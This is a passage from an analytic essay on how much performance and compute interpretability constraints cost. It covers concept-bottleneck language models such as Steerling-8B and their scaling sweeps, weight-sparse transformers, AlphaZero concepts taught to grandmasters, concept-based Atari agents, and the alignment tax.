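|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The third row is the best evidence against the objection. The model had not yet been trained to respond to steering, but adding a concept's vector still made the text express that concept much more strongly. The vectors therefore influence the output roughly as their names suggest, at least on average. However, about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, did not become active at any steering strength. The test also shows only that a strong push toward a concept can change the text, not how much the model relies on that concept without steering.

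Describing the concept in the prompt gave better text and a higher combined score than steering. During mid-training, the developers added four short phases that taught the model to activate an injected concept and to favour words associated with it. Mid-training almost closed the gap between steering and prompting, but the developers did not repeat the prompting test on the mid-trained model.

Two 10-billion-token training runs differed only in whether they included the steering phases. The combined steering score was 1.189 with the phases and 1.088 without them. With the phases, accuracy was 1.4 points higher on MMLU and 1.6 points lower on GSM8K, and it differed by less than a point on three other benchmarks. Teaching the model to respond to its concepts therefore seems to cause little loss of capability, at least in a run of this length.

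Suppressing a concept is less straightforward. When the developers subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "Publisher" and "ISBN" became less likely. But the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because subtracting a vector raises the score of every word that points in the opposite direction. The developers now lower only the scores of words that the concept promotes, and also push the hidden states away from the concept. This prevents the side effect on unrelated words. However, a model that avoids a topic's vocabulary may still use what it knows about the topic. The steering scores in the table cover only attempts to strengthen a concept.

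All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability barely reduces performance. The company has released the base model's weights and code, so outside researchers can measure the named concepts' share and check whether removing a concept changes the model's answers or only its choice of words.

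## Whether the cost grows with model size

Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading language models, so developers of larger models would need to know how the performance loss from a concept module changes with model size. The loss could be the same at every scale, or it could grow with training compute, so that a loss too small to notice in a small model becomes serious in a large one.

A fixed offset could mean that the constrained model is always 0.1 nats behind, or that it always needs twice the compute. These differ when loss has an irreducible floor, as in the curve used earlier to convert loss gaps into compute. If the gap is always 0.1 nats, the constrained model matches an unconstrained model trained with 1/1.7 of the compute when the unconstrained loss is 3.0, but only a fifth of the compute when that loss is 2.2. If the constrained model instead always needs twice the compute,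 its loss gap shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04 nats between the same two points. So a constant loss gap can mean that the constrained model needs a growing multiple of the compute, and a shrinking gap doesn't prove that this multiple is falling.

### The equal-compute sweep

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion language models, each with and without a concept module, with backbones of about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The module was the same kind as Steerling-8B's and used the same concept library at every size. It includes a residual, so the constraint is fairly loose.

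The team chose four compute budgets for each family and compared four to six model sizes at each budget. At a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. By the team's formula, 10¹⁹ operations can train a plain model (one without a concept module) with 200 million parameters on about 5.4 billion tokens, but one with 1.5 billion parameters on only 0.9 billion. The module also uses operations, so adding it to the smaller model reduces the training text from 5.4 to 4.1 billion tokens.

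A model that is too small cannot make full use of its training text, and one that is too large sees too little text. Loss plotted against the logarithm of model size therefore makes a U shape, to which the team fitted a parabola:

L = w·(log P − log P\*)² + L\*

Here P is the number of parameters and w sets how steep the sides are. The bottom of the parabola gives the best model size for that budget, P\*, and the lowest loss achievable with it, L\*. The team fitted a power law, L\* = a·C^s, to the L\* values from each family's four budgets, where C is the compute and s is the slope of a straight line through the logarithms of the four points. If a plain family and its concept counterpart have the same s, the ratio between their losses is the same at every budget.

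A separate formula, fitted to all the runs in a family at once, estimates the irreducible loss L∞:

L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^p + B/D^q

D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines.

### A fixed offset or a narrowing gap

The fitted slopes differ between the concept models and the plain ones. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as "a fixed offset, not a growing tax", and describe both kinds of model as following the same slope with a small constant gap.

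| Family | Loss exponent s (90% interval) | Irreducible loss in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, plain | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion, plain | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 1.942 (1.00 to 2.10) |

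The intervals for the loss exponents do not overlap within either pair, and the difference favours the concept models. With each tenfold increase in compute, their loss falls by an extra 2.3% relative to the plain models in the autoregressive pair, and by an extra 4.3% in the diffusion pair. Elsewhere in the report, the team describes the offset as a small, fixed shift in the exponents. But a shift in the exponent makes the gap in loss change with compute, so that gap cannot be constant. If these trends continued, the concept models would close a 5% gap after about two tenfold increases in the autoregressive pair and about one in the diffusion pair, and would then pull ahead.

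The team doesn't expect the steeper slopes to last. It attributes them to the fixed concept library, which is too large for the smallest models. The module grows in proportion to the hidden state's width, while the backbone grows with the square of the width times the number of layers, so the module's share falls quickly as models get larger. The compute column in the next table uses the team's formula for operations per token.

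| Backbone | Module's share of parameters | Module's share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 66% |
| 85 million | 55% | 34% |
| 400 million | 26% | 16% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 5 billion | 5% | 4% |
| Steerling-8B | 4% | 3% |

The team expects the module to make up less than 1% of a frontier-scale model's parameters. This assumes that larger models would keep the same 33,732 known concepts. If a developer used a more detailed library for a more capable model, the module's share would be larger.

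The module's falling share of compute can explain only part of the steeper slopes. Suppose the best backbone grows from 200 million parameters at the smallest concept budget to 1.5 billion at the largest, roughly as the fits imply. The module's share of compute then falls from 24% to 9%, which would lower the loss by about 1% under the plain autoregressive models' scaling law. Over the same range, the difference in slope amounts to 3.4% in the autoregressive pair and 6.3% in the diffusion pair. Small models also have to predict all 33,732 concepts from a much narrower hidden state, which may account for some of the rest. The team could test its explanation by giving smaller models shorter concept lists and checking whether the slopes match.

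If the explanation is right, the narrowing gap is weak evidence about large models. As models grow, the handicap of an oversized library could fade while some other drawback of the constraint slowly increased. The gap would then narrow at first and widen later, and a sweep of small models would show only the narrowing.

The fitted irreducible losses have a similar problem. With concepts, the estimated floor for autoregressive models drops from 1.857 to 1.193 nats. But a constraint can only raise the true floor or leave it unchanged, because both families predict the same text and its inherent unpredictability doesn't depend on the model. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the best possible concept model would give the right token almost twice the probability, on geometric average, that the best possible plain model would. Madsen and colleagues explain that their formula absorbs the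 small models' handicap into L∞, so the estimates can't be used to determine whether the constraint raises the true floor. The intervals don't account for this problem because they measure scatter around the chosen formula, not whether the formula is right.

The diffusion results also depend on how the team estimates the loss. Four estimators applied to the same plain diffusion models gave loss exponents from −0.071 to −0.039 and floors from 1.9 to 3.4 nats. The exponent varies because it depends on how much text the model has to fill in. It was −0.120 with 10% of the tokens masked and −0.013 with 90% masked, since extra compute barely helps a model predict text from almost no context. The team used the same estimator for the plain and concept models, so the comparison is fair, but the gap might narrow at a different rate under another estimator.

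The module also had no consistent effect on the best model size, P\*. As compute grew, P\* rose faster with concepts than without them in the autoregressive pair (exponents of 0.621 and 0.528) but more slowly in the diffusion pair (0.503 and 0.632). An appendix gives the diffusion exponent with concepts as 0.686 in its text and 0.503 in its table.

### How far the measurements reach

The sweep covers less than two orders of magnitude of compute, although Madsen and colleagues describe the comparison as covering three. The budgets for plain models span a factor of 17, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and those for concept models span a factor of 31, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰. Comparisons between the two stop near 10²⁰. The team estimates that Meta's LLaMA 3 8B used roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 16 times as many as Steerling-8B. That is about 12,000 times the largest budget with a paired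 comparison, and LLaMA 3 8B is much smaller than frontier models.

Steerling-8B is the only model trained with far more compute than the sweep covered. It used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the sweep's largest budget for models with concepts, and its loss was 2.72 nats. A straight-line extrapolation of the power law for diffusion models with concepts predicted 2.25 nats. The loss curve evidently flattens as compute grows, so the exponents in the table describe only the range in which the team measured them.

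The formula with an irreducible loss came much closer, predicting 2.61 nats. The team takes this as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models the way they plan ordinary ones. But an error of 0.11 nats is large when the question is whether a small gap has grown. A rough reconstruction of the fitted curve suggests that Steerling-8B only reached the loss predicted for about a third of its compute. A widening gap could explain the shortfall, but so could Steerling-8B's masking schedule and data mixture, both of which differed from those in the sweep. These explanations can't be separated without a plain model of the same size and training.

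A loss gap can also stay small if larger models rely more on the residual, but that would make them harder to interpret. The team found no sign of this. In both concept families, the share of each prediction that came from concepts rose with compute, as did the match between concept vectors and their names. Steerling-8B fell slightly short of the trends from smaller models, with a concept share of 0.876 against a predicted 0.919 and a match score of 3.77 out of 5 against a predicted 3.87. But the concept share includes unknown concepts, so we can't tell from it whether larger models rely more on the named ones.

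These trends are also noisy, partly because models trained with the same compute can differ in size. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of parameter count and training tokens. Compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation in the interpretability measures, while parameters and tokens together explained 62% to 94%. Larger models detected concepts more accurately and kept known and unknown concepts more distinct. More training text brought the concept vectors closer to the meaning of their names.

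These effects could lead to a higher loss. A developer who wants concept vectors that match their names as closely as possible might have to train a smaller model on more text, even though another division of the budget would give a lower loss. The sweep doesn't measure this increase because it compares each family at its lowest loss.

The sweep indicates that adding this module does not cause a widening loss gap in either type of model between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. This fits the earlier results of Ismail and colleagues, who found nearly equal benchmark averages with and without concepts at three model sizes. The sweep provides little evidence about stricter constraints. The Guide Labs team tested a version without the residual at only one size, so that test can't show whether its larger penalty would grow with model size.

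### Weight-sparse transformers

The concept module acts only on the last hidden state, while weight-sparse training constrains the whole network and costs far more. Gao and colleagues limit how many connections each neuron can have instead of naming concepts. This discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

The researchers trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary dense matrices and kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until about 999 in 1,000 were zero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

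To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed everything else in the network at its average value. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the circuits averaged about a sixteenth of the size of a dense model's. When they disabled only a task's circuit, performance on that task dropped sharply.

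Widening a sparse model improves the trade-off between small circuits and low loss. This improvement is relative to smaller sparse models, so it doesn't show that sparse models catch up with dense ones as they grow. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models, but they don't show how that multiple changes with model size. Their appendix on computing systems explains why it is hard to reduce. Graphics processors multiply matrices in large blocks of neighbouring numbers, but the nonzero weights of a sparse model are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program can therefore run at full speed while mostly multiplying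 by zero, or skip the zeros and run at about a sixteenth of the speed. Skipping them was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. The chip can also speed up matrices in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but at most twofold.

Training also involves dense work, because the method computes an update for every weight, including those it is about to set to zero, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. The model starts dense and becomes sparse gradually, which adds more computation. The team thinks both the software and the training method could be improved considerably, but argues that chips built for sparse models could never be as efficient as chips built for dense ones, because the wiring needed to send any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up space. The penalty range of 100 to 1,000 therefore combines the effect of the constraint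 on learning with the inefficiency of the hardware, without showing how much each contributes.

These models may also become less interpretable as they grow. The team had difficulty preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an unsolved problem. The compute penalty comes from small models trained on code, so applying it to models with billions of parameters would be risky.

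To avoid the cost of training a large sparse model, Gao and colleagues also trained a small one alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's variable for quotation mark type and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. They suggest doing this for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. These experiments were preliminary and used four-layer models.

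### How much of a sparse model people can read

A small circuit explains what its weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026) tested whether a single description could cover everything a weight does. They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which generated up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the word follows a quotation mark".

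They tested each rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applied. This should restore at least 75% of the lost performance, and switching the weight on everywhere else should restore no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text, because a rule that always applies would restore all the lost performance without explaining anything. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

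| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the strictest test gives. Drori's two models provide the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text, and the share of readable weights was about six times as large in the sparse one. In both sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. Most nonzero weights still had no reliable short description, even in these small models. Some may need a longer description or make sense only in combination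 with others. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

Drori's sparse model is less strictly constrained than Gao and colleagues' model because it combines a sparse core with a dense output layer. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this design recovers more of the lost capability than making the whole network sparse. Fewer of the weights in Drori's model passed the test, but the two models were trained on different text, so the dense output layer may not be the reason.

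## Whether the cost grows when tasks exceed human concepts

The experiments on model size used ordinary text and simple code, for which people have plenty of concepts. A constraint could reduce performance much more on tasks where models outperform people. The argument is that some tasks require distinctions people do not draw. A model confined to human concepts could not draw them either, so it would fall further behind an unconstrained model as tasks went further beyond those concepts.

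Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a qualification, because the increase in loss depends on how much information the missing concepts would have added about the answer, as well as on how many are missing. Naming one of 200 equally common bird species takes 7.6 bits. If human concepts carry 95% of that, the constrained model's loss is at least 0.38 bits higher. Suppose instead that past prices carry 0.002 bits about whether a share will rise tomorrow, enough to predict correctly 52.6% of the time, and that human concepts carry none of it. Human concepts cover this task far worse than the bird task, but the constraint adds only 0.002 bits to the loss.

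### Learning without human examples

The clearest cases of models outperforming people come from board games. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned Go partly from human experts' moves and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. In a blog post quoted by Scientific American, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

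The match doesn't isolate the effect of human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a different design, with one neural network in place of several. In a better comparison, DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network overtook it in playing strength within a day of training and became much stronger.

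That experiment constrained the training data but let the network trained on human moves form any internal variables that lowered its loss. That network was weaker because training rewarded it for matching human moves, even when they were mistakes. The self-play network was also free to use human concepts wherever they helped. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) studied a later DeepMind system that also learned chess through self-play, and found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations, although it had never seen a human game.

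In games such as chess, a model limited to human concepts can still draw every distinction it needs. There are 12 kinds of chess piece and 64 squares, so 768 yes-or-no facts such as "white knight on f3" describe the whole board. With a few more facts about castling, pawn captures and repeated positions, they determine the best move. A model could use these facts as its named concepts and all of AlphaZero as its final step. It would play exactly as well as AlphaZero and be no easier to understand. A chess concept beyond human knowledge is therefore a useful combination of facts that people can already name, and a constraint excludes it only by limiting what the model computes after the named concepts. A medical scan, by contrast, may contain a relevant pattern that no listed concept records.

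### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The team compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position with others it had rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that could explain the preference:

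minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step t and rejected continuation j

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the corresponding list for rejected continuation j. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps most of its entries at zero. As written, v = 0 satisfies every condition, so in practice the preferred continuation presumably has to score higher by some margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. To favour advanced concepts, the team used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move.

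The researchers then checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Many candidates may have applied to only one position, so we can't infer from this figure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

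The last filter was for novelty. The team recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The team counted a concept as novel if the main directions of the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test is indirect because it measures how AlphaZero represents positions from human games, not what the players were thinking.

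Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions without any label or explanation of the concept, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
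| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players' score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes in this pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it appears. The study also had no control group. The team acknowledges that the first round may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, and calls the result a proof of concept.

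The puzzles suggest that much of the new knowledge consists of familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations. In one, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of the Black king, then withdraws the bishop to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. In one possible continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then better because the pawn move has exposed the Black king, and would otherwise be losing. The grandmaster did not find this plan, although chess players have words for every part of it.

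Sometimes a model differs from people in how much weight it gives a familiar concept. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved playing for space despite having less material. AlphaZero prioritized space and active pieces, while people tend to put the king's safety first. A model limited to human concepts could still weigh them differently from people. For example, a bottleneck with scores for space, activity and king safety could learn AlphaZero's priorities if its final step were flexible enough to change them from position to position.

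The study is good evidence that a model can have useful chess ideas that top players overlook. But it tested whether people can learn these ideas, and did not measure how much weaker AlphaZero would be if it were restricted to human concepts.

### Atari agents that use named concepts

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built agents for Atari video games that have to act through human concepts. The agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas turn this list into relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts alone, with no side channel, and the team then converts it into a decision tree that people can read.

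In nine games, SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary agents that learned from the screen image, and slightly better in five of them. Both kinds trained on 20 million frames, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

The comparison favoured SCoBots in several ways. They received nearly error-free object lists from the game's memory, so they did not have to learn to recognise objects from images. A simulated detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels noticeably lowered scores only in *Kangaroo*. People also removed concepts they considered unimportant for each game, and in some games added rewards that the ordinary agents did not receive. In *Skiing*, SCoBots reached human scores with an extra reward for approaching the flags and going faster. Without such help, both they and the ordinary agents did worse than random play.

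Using human concepts probably reduces performance so little mainly because the concepts suit the games. Programmers built these games out of a few moving objects, so a list of objects contains most of what matters. Delfosse and colleagues point out that *MsPacman* also requires navigating a maze, which their concepts do not cover. They leave such games to future work, so their results do not show what happens when a game requires concepts that are not on the list.

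One of their experiments removed the relations between objects and left only the properties of individual objects. Agents with a neural network as the final step did significantly worse in just one game, because the network could compute distances and speeds itself. Agents with a decision tree did worse in six. So a gap in the concept list may barely lower performance when a flexible network follows the concepts, but the concepts the network computes to fill it have no names. If the final step has to be readable, the same gap lowers performance more.

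Human concepts also exposed a fault in how an agent played *Pong*. The decision tree showed that the agent was following the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. The heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation above 99%, because the game moves the paddle to follow the ball. When the team hid the opponent, both SCoBots and ordinary agents dropped to the level of random play. Removing the opponent from the SCoBots' concept list fixed this drop, because they could no longer rely on the misleading shortcut.

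### Building, learning and naming new concepts

A fixed list of concepts can describe more ideas than it contains if the model's final step can combine them. The 33,732 known concepts in Steerling-8B form about 569 million pairs, and such combinations could represent ideas for which nobody has a word. But combining concepts cannot separate inputs that match on every concept, such as the two brown-winged species in the earlier example. Combinations also become harder to understand as they grow. A person can follow "pawn advanced and king exposed", but probably not a rule with forty conditions, so complex combinations may preserve accuracy but lose the understanding that the constraint was meant to provide.

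People can also learn new concepts, as the grandmasters apparently did, and developers can then add these to a constrained model. But someone has to find the concepts first, and Schut and colleagues found theirs in a model trained without the constraint. If this is the usual order, developers would have to train an unconstrained model, extract its concepts and teach them to people before training the constrained model. The constrained model would always lag behind the unconstrained one, and developing it would take this extra work. Concept modules with unnamed concepts shorten the process by letting the model use a concept before anyone understands it, but until someone does, the model is not confined to human concepts.

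Another proposal is to coin words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines have different concepts and need a shared language to communicate them. They say a good new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They demonstrate this with one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied.

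People already had the ideas of length and variety, so these examples show that a new word can help people control a model, but not that it can help them understand a concept only the model has. Renaming "concept 5,127" also does not make it a human concept if people cannot tell when it applies. In the chess study, the players seem to have learned from examples without any words. Schut and colleagues note that a truly new concept is hard to put into words because a description in ordinary language inevitably resembles existing concepts.

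### Whether strong models converge on the same concepts

The gap between human and machine concepts might also shrink as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues report that larger vision and language models become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, and hypothesise that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If human concepts reflect the same reality, stronger models might need fewer concepts that people lack.

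This last step requires more than agreement between models, because two models can agree with each other and still differ from people. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, a larger CLIP network initially matched human similarity judgments less often than a smaller one. AlphaZero's network contains many human chess concepts, which is better evidence of overlap with people, but it also contains the plans that grandmasters missed.

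Researchers dispute the convergence itself. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on a similarity scale where 1 means that two models arrange their inputs in the same way. Trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864. Training therefore made the models less alike, and much of their similarity comes from their common architecture. The paper concludes that language models share a representation of their inputs but diverge in how they reason, which it says limits the hypothesis but does not refute it.

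*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measures of how representations vary together cannot determine what a representation stands for when two things usually occur together. The *Pong* agents' internal variables, for example, would have followed the ball's height almost perfectly, although they were tracking the paddle. Two models could likewise have very similar representations without either having the concept a person would infer. The paper suggests that studying how a system uses a representation in a task would give stronger evidence. It also cites a technical challenge to the hypothesis, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026).

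### How much of a language model's processing it can put into words

A language model learns from human writing, so its concepts may be closer to ours than those of a system that teaches itself chess. A related paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), measured how much of the processing in Claude, Anthropic's language model, depends on internal representations that the model could express as words.

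Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later in the text. To calculate these directions, the team measured how small changes in a layer affect the last layer, then averaged the effects over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

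Multiplying J by the table that converts the last layer into token scores gives one direction per token. The averaging is meant to find concepts the model could talk about in many contexts, including concepts it does not mention in the current text. The team calls combinations of a few of these directions, typically up to 25, the J-space.

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of activation variance at any layer, and in the middle layers about 25 of its directions were active at a time. It still had a large influence on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer the spider without naming it. When the team replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

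They repeated this with 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. They used a separate method to estimate the model's representation of that step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. When they swapped the inside part for that of another concept, the answer changed to match that concept in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of cases. This fell to 6% when they kept the J-space fixed, so most of the outside part's effect passed through the J-space.

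The team also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position across a range of layers, but kept those for the words the model was about to write. Even the strongest version hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, finding answers in a passage, or judging sentiment and grammar. But accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, and translation, summarising and sonnet writing got much worse. Performance on school mathematics fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

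Features outside the J-space were mostly low-level ones, such as those that track syntax, and people have names for many of them, so the 90% figure is not the share of processing that uses concepts people lack. For example, the model tracked the length of a line of text to break it in the right place, without any number appearing in the J-space. Line length is a human concept, even though the model was not prepared to report it. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and a share of variance does not measure importance.

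The results suggest that restricting a model to concepts it can put into words would disrupt much of its ordinary processing. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and correct grammar. But the tasks that required the most deliberate reasoning relied most on concepts the model can put into words. If this held for harder tasks, difficulty alone would not make a model rely less on human concepts.

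But people wrote the questions about unstated steps and chose steps with known names, so the questions cannot show how a model would represent an idea that nobody has had. A demonstration in which the lens showed the model identifying a protein's function from its raw sequence comes closer to testing this. The function has a human name, but the patterns in the sequence that led the model to it may not.

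AI systems wrote the mathematics they produced in 2026 in human notation, which people can check, but a system could have found a proof using internal variables that correspond to nothing in that notation. In one small example, the internal variables did match the notation. As Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space at successively later layers. Research mathematics may not work the same way.

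### The missing experiment

None of these studies applies the same constraint to tasks that vary in how well human concepts cover them. The Go experiment constrained the data, the Atari agents played games that suited their concepts, and neither AlphaZero nor Claude was constrained to use human concepts. Experiments that train bottlenecks on fewer and fewer bird attributes come closer, but they withhold concepts that people already have.

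A direct test would use the same network, compute, strictness of constraint and form of final step for every task. It would also need a measure of how well human concepts cover each task that does not depend on the constrained model's accuracy. Otherwise, low accuracy would count as proof of poor coverage, and the result would be true by definition. One option is to order tasks by how far the best unconstrained models outperform human experts. This measure is imperfect because a model can also outperform experts by calculating faster with familiar concepts.

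Chess would be a good place to start. Researchers could train pairs of networks by self-play, with one network in each pair having to choose its moves through a fixed list of human chess concepts and a simple final step. They could compare the pairs at every level from beginner to well beyond grandmaster, with search turned off so that the constrained network could not make up for missing concepts by looking further ahead. If the constrained network matched the other up to grandmaster level and then fell behind, that would support the argument. If it fell behind much earlier, the more likely causes would be poor recognition of the concepts or a final step too simple to combine them. To test whether missing concepts caused the gap, the researchers could add the ones that Schut and colleagues found and see whether the gap narrowed.

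## Whether frontier developers would accept the cost

Demand from customers or regulators could matter more than the size of the burden when developers decide whether to accept a concept constraint. AI safety researchers use the term alignment tax for the extra burden of building an aligned AI system (one that reliably does what its developers intend) rather than an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes money, developers' time, added compute and lost performance. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, one approach is to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination. Researchers can also try to reduce it. A concept constraint is strictly an alignment tax only if readable concepts help people align the model, but developers would weigh the burden in the same way.

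### Three kinds of tax

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. The performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs than an unaligned baseline. Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, suggests measuring it by the extra compute the model needs at inference (when people use it) to make up the difference. If the model has to write two answers each time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure works for a language model that can recover lost quality by trying again, but not for a bottleneck whose concepts fail to separate two bird species, because further attempts add no information.

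The development tax covers researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, and Leike's rough guess is that this cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He notes that most of that cost doesn't depend on the model's size. Most of the cost of a concept library may not either, since a developer could reuse its labels for a larger model, although a more detailed library would need new labels.

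The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Aligning GPT-3 after pretraining took OpenAI about nine months, and Leike wrote that by then the company could do it in three. A concept module acts during pretraining, so most of the delay it causes comes from the additional compute and falls outside Leike's definition.

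### From a compute factor to a delay

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose a developer's training compute grows at this rate, and a constraint multiplies the compute needed to reach any given loss by k. The developer then reaches that loss ln(k)/ln(5) years later, because its compute takes that long to grow k-fold. For k = 2, the delay is 0.69/1.61, or 0.43 years. The last column of the table shows the delay if growth slowed to threefold a year.

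| Compute factor | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 1 week | 1.4 weeks |
| 1.2 | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 25 months |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |

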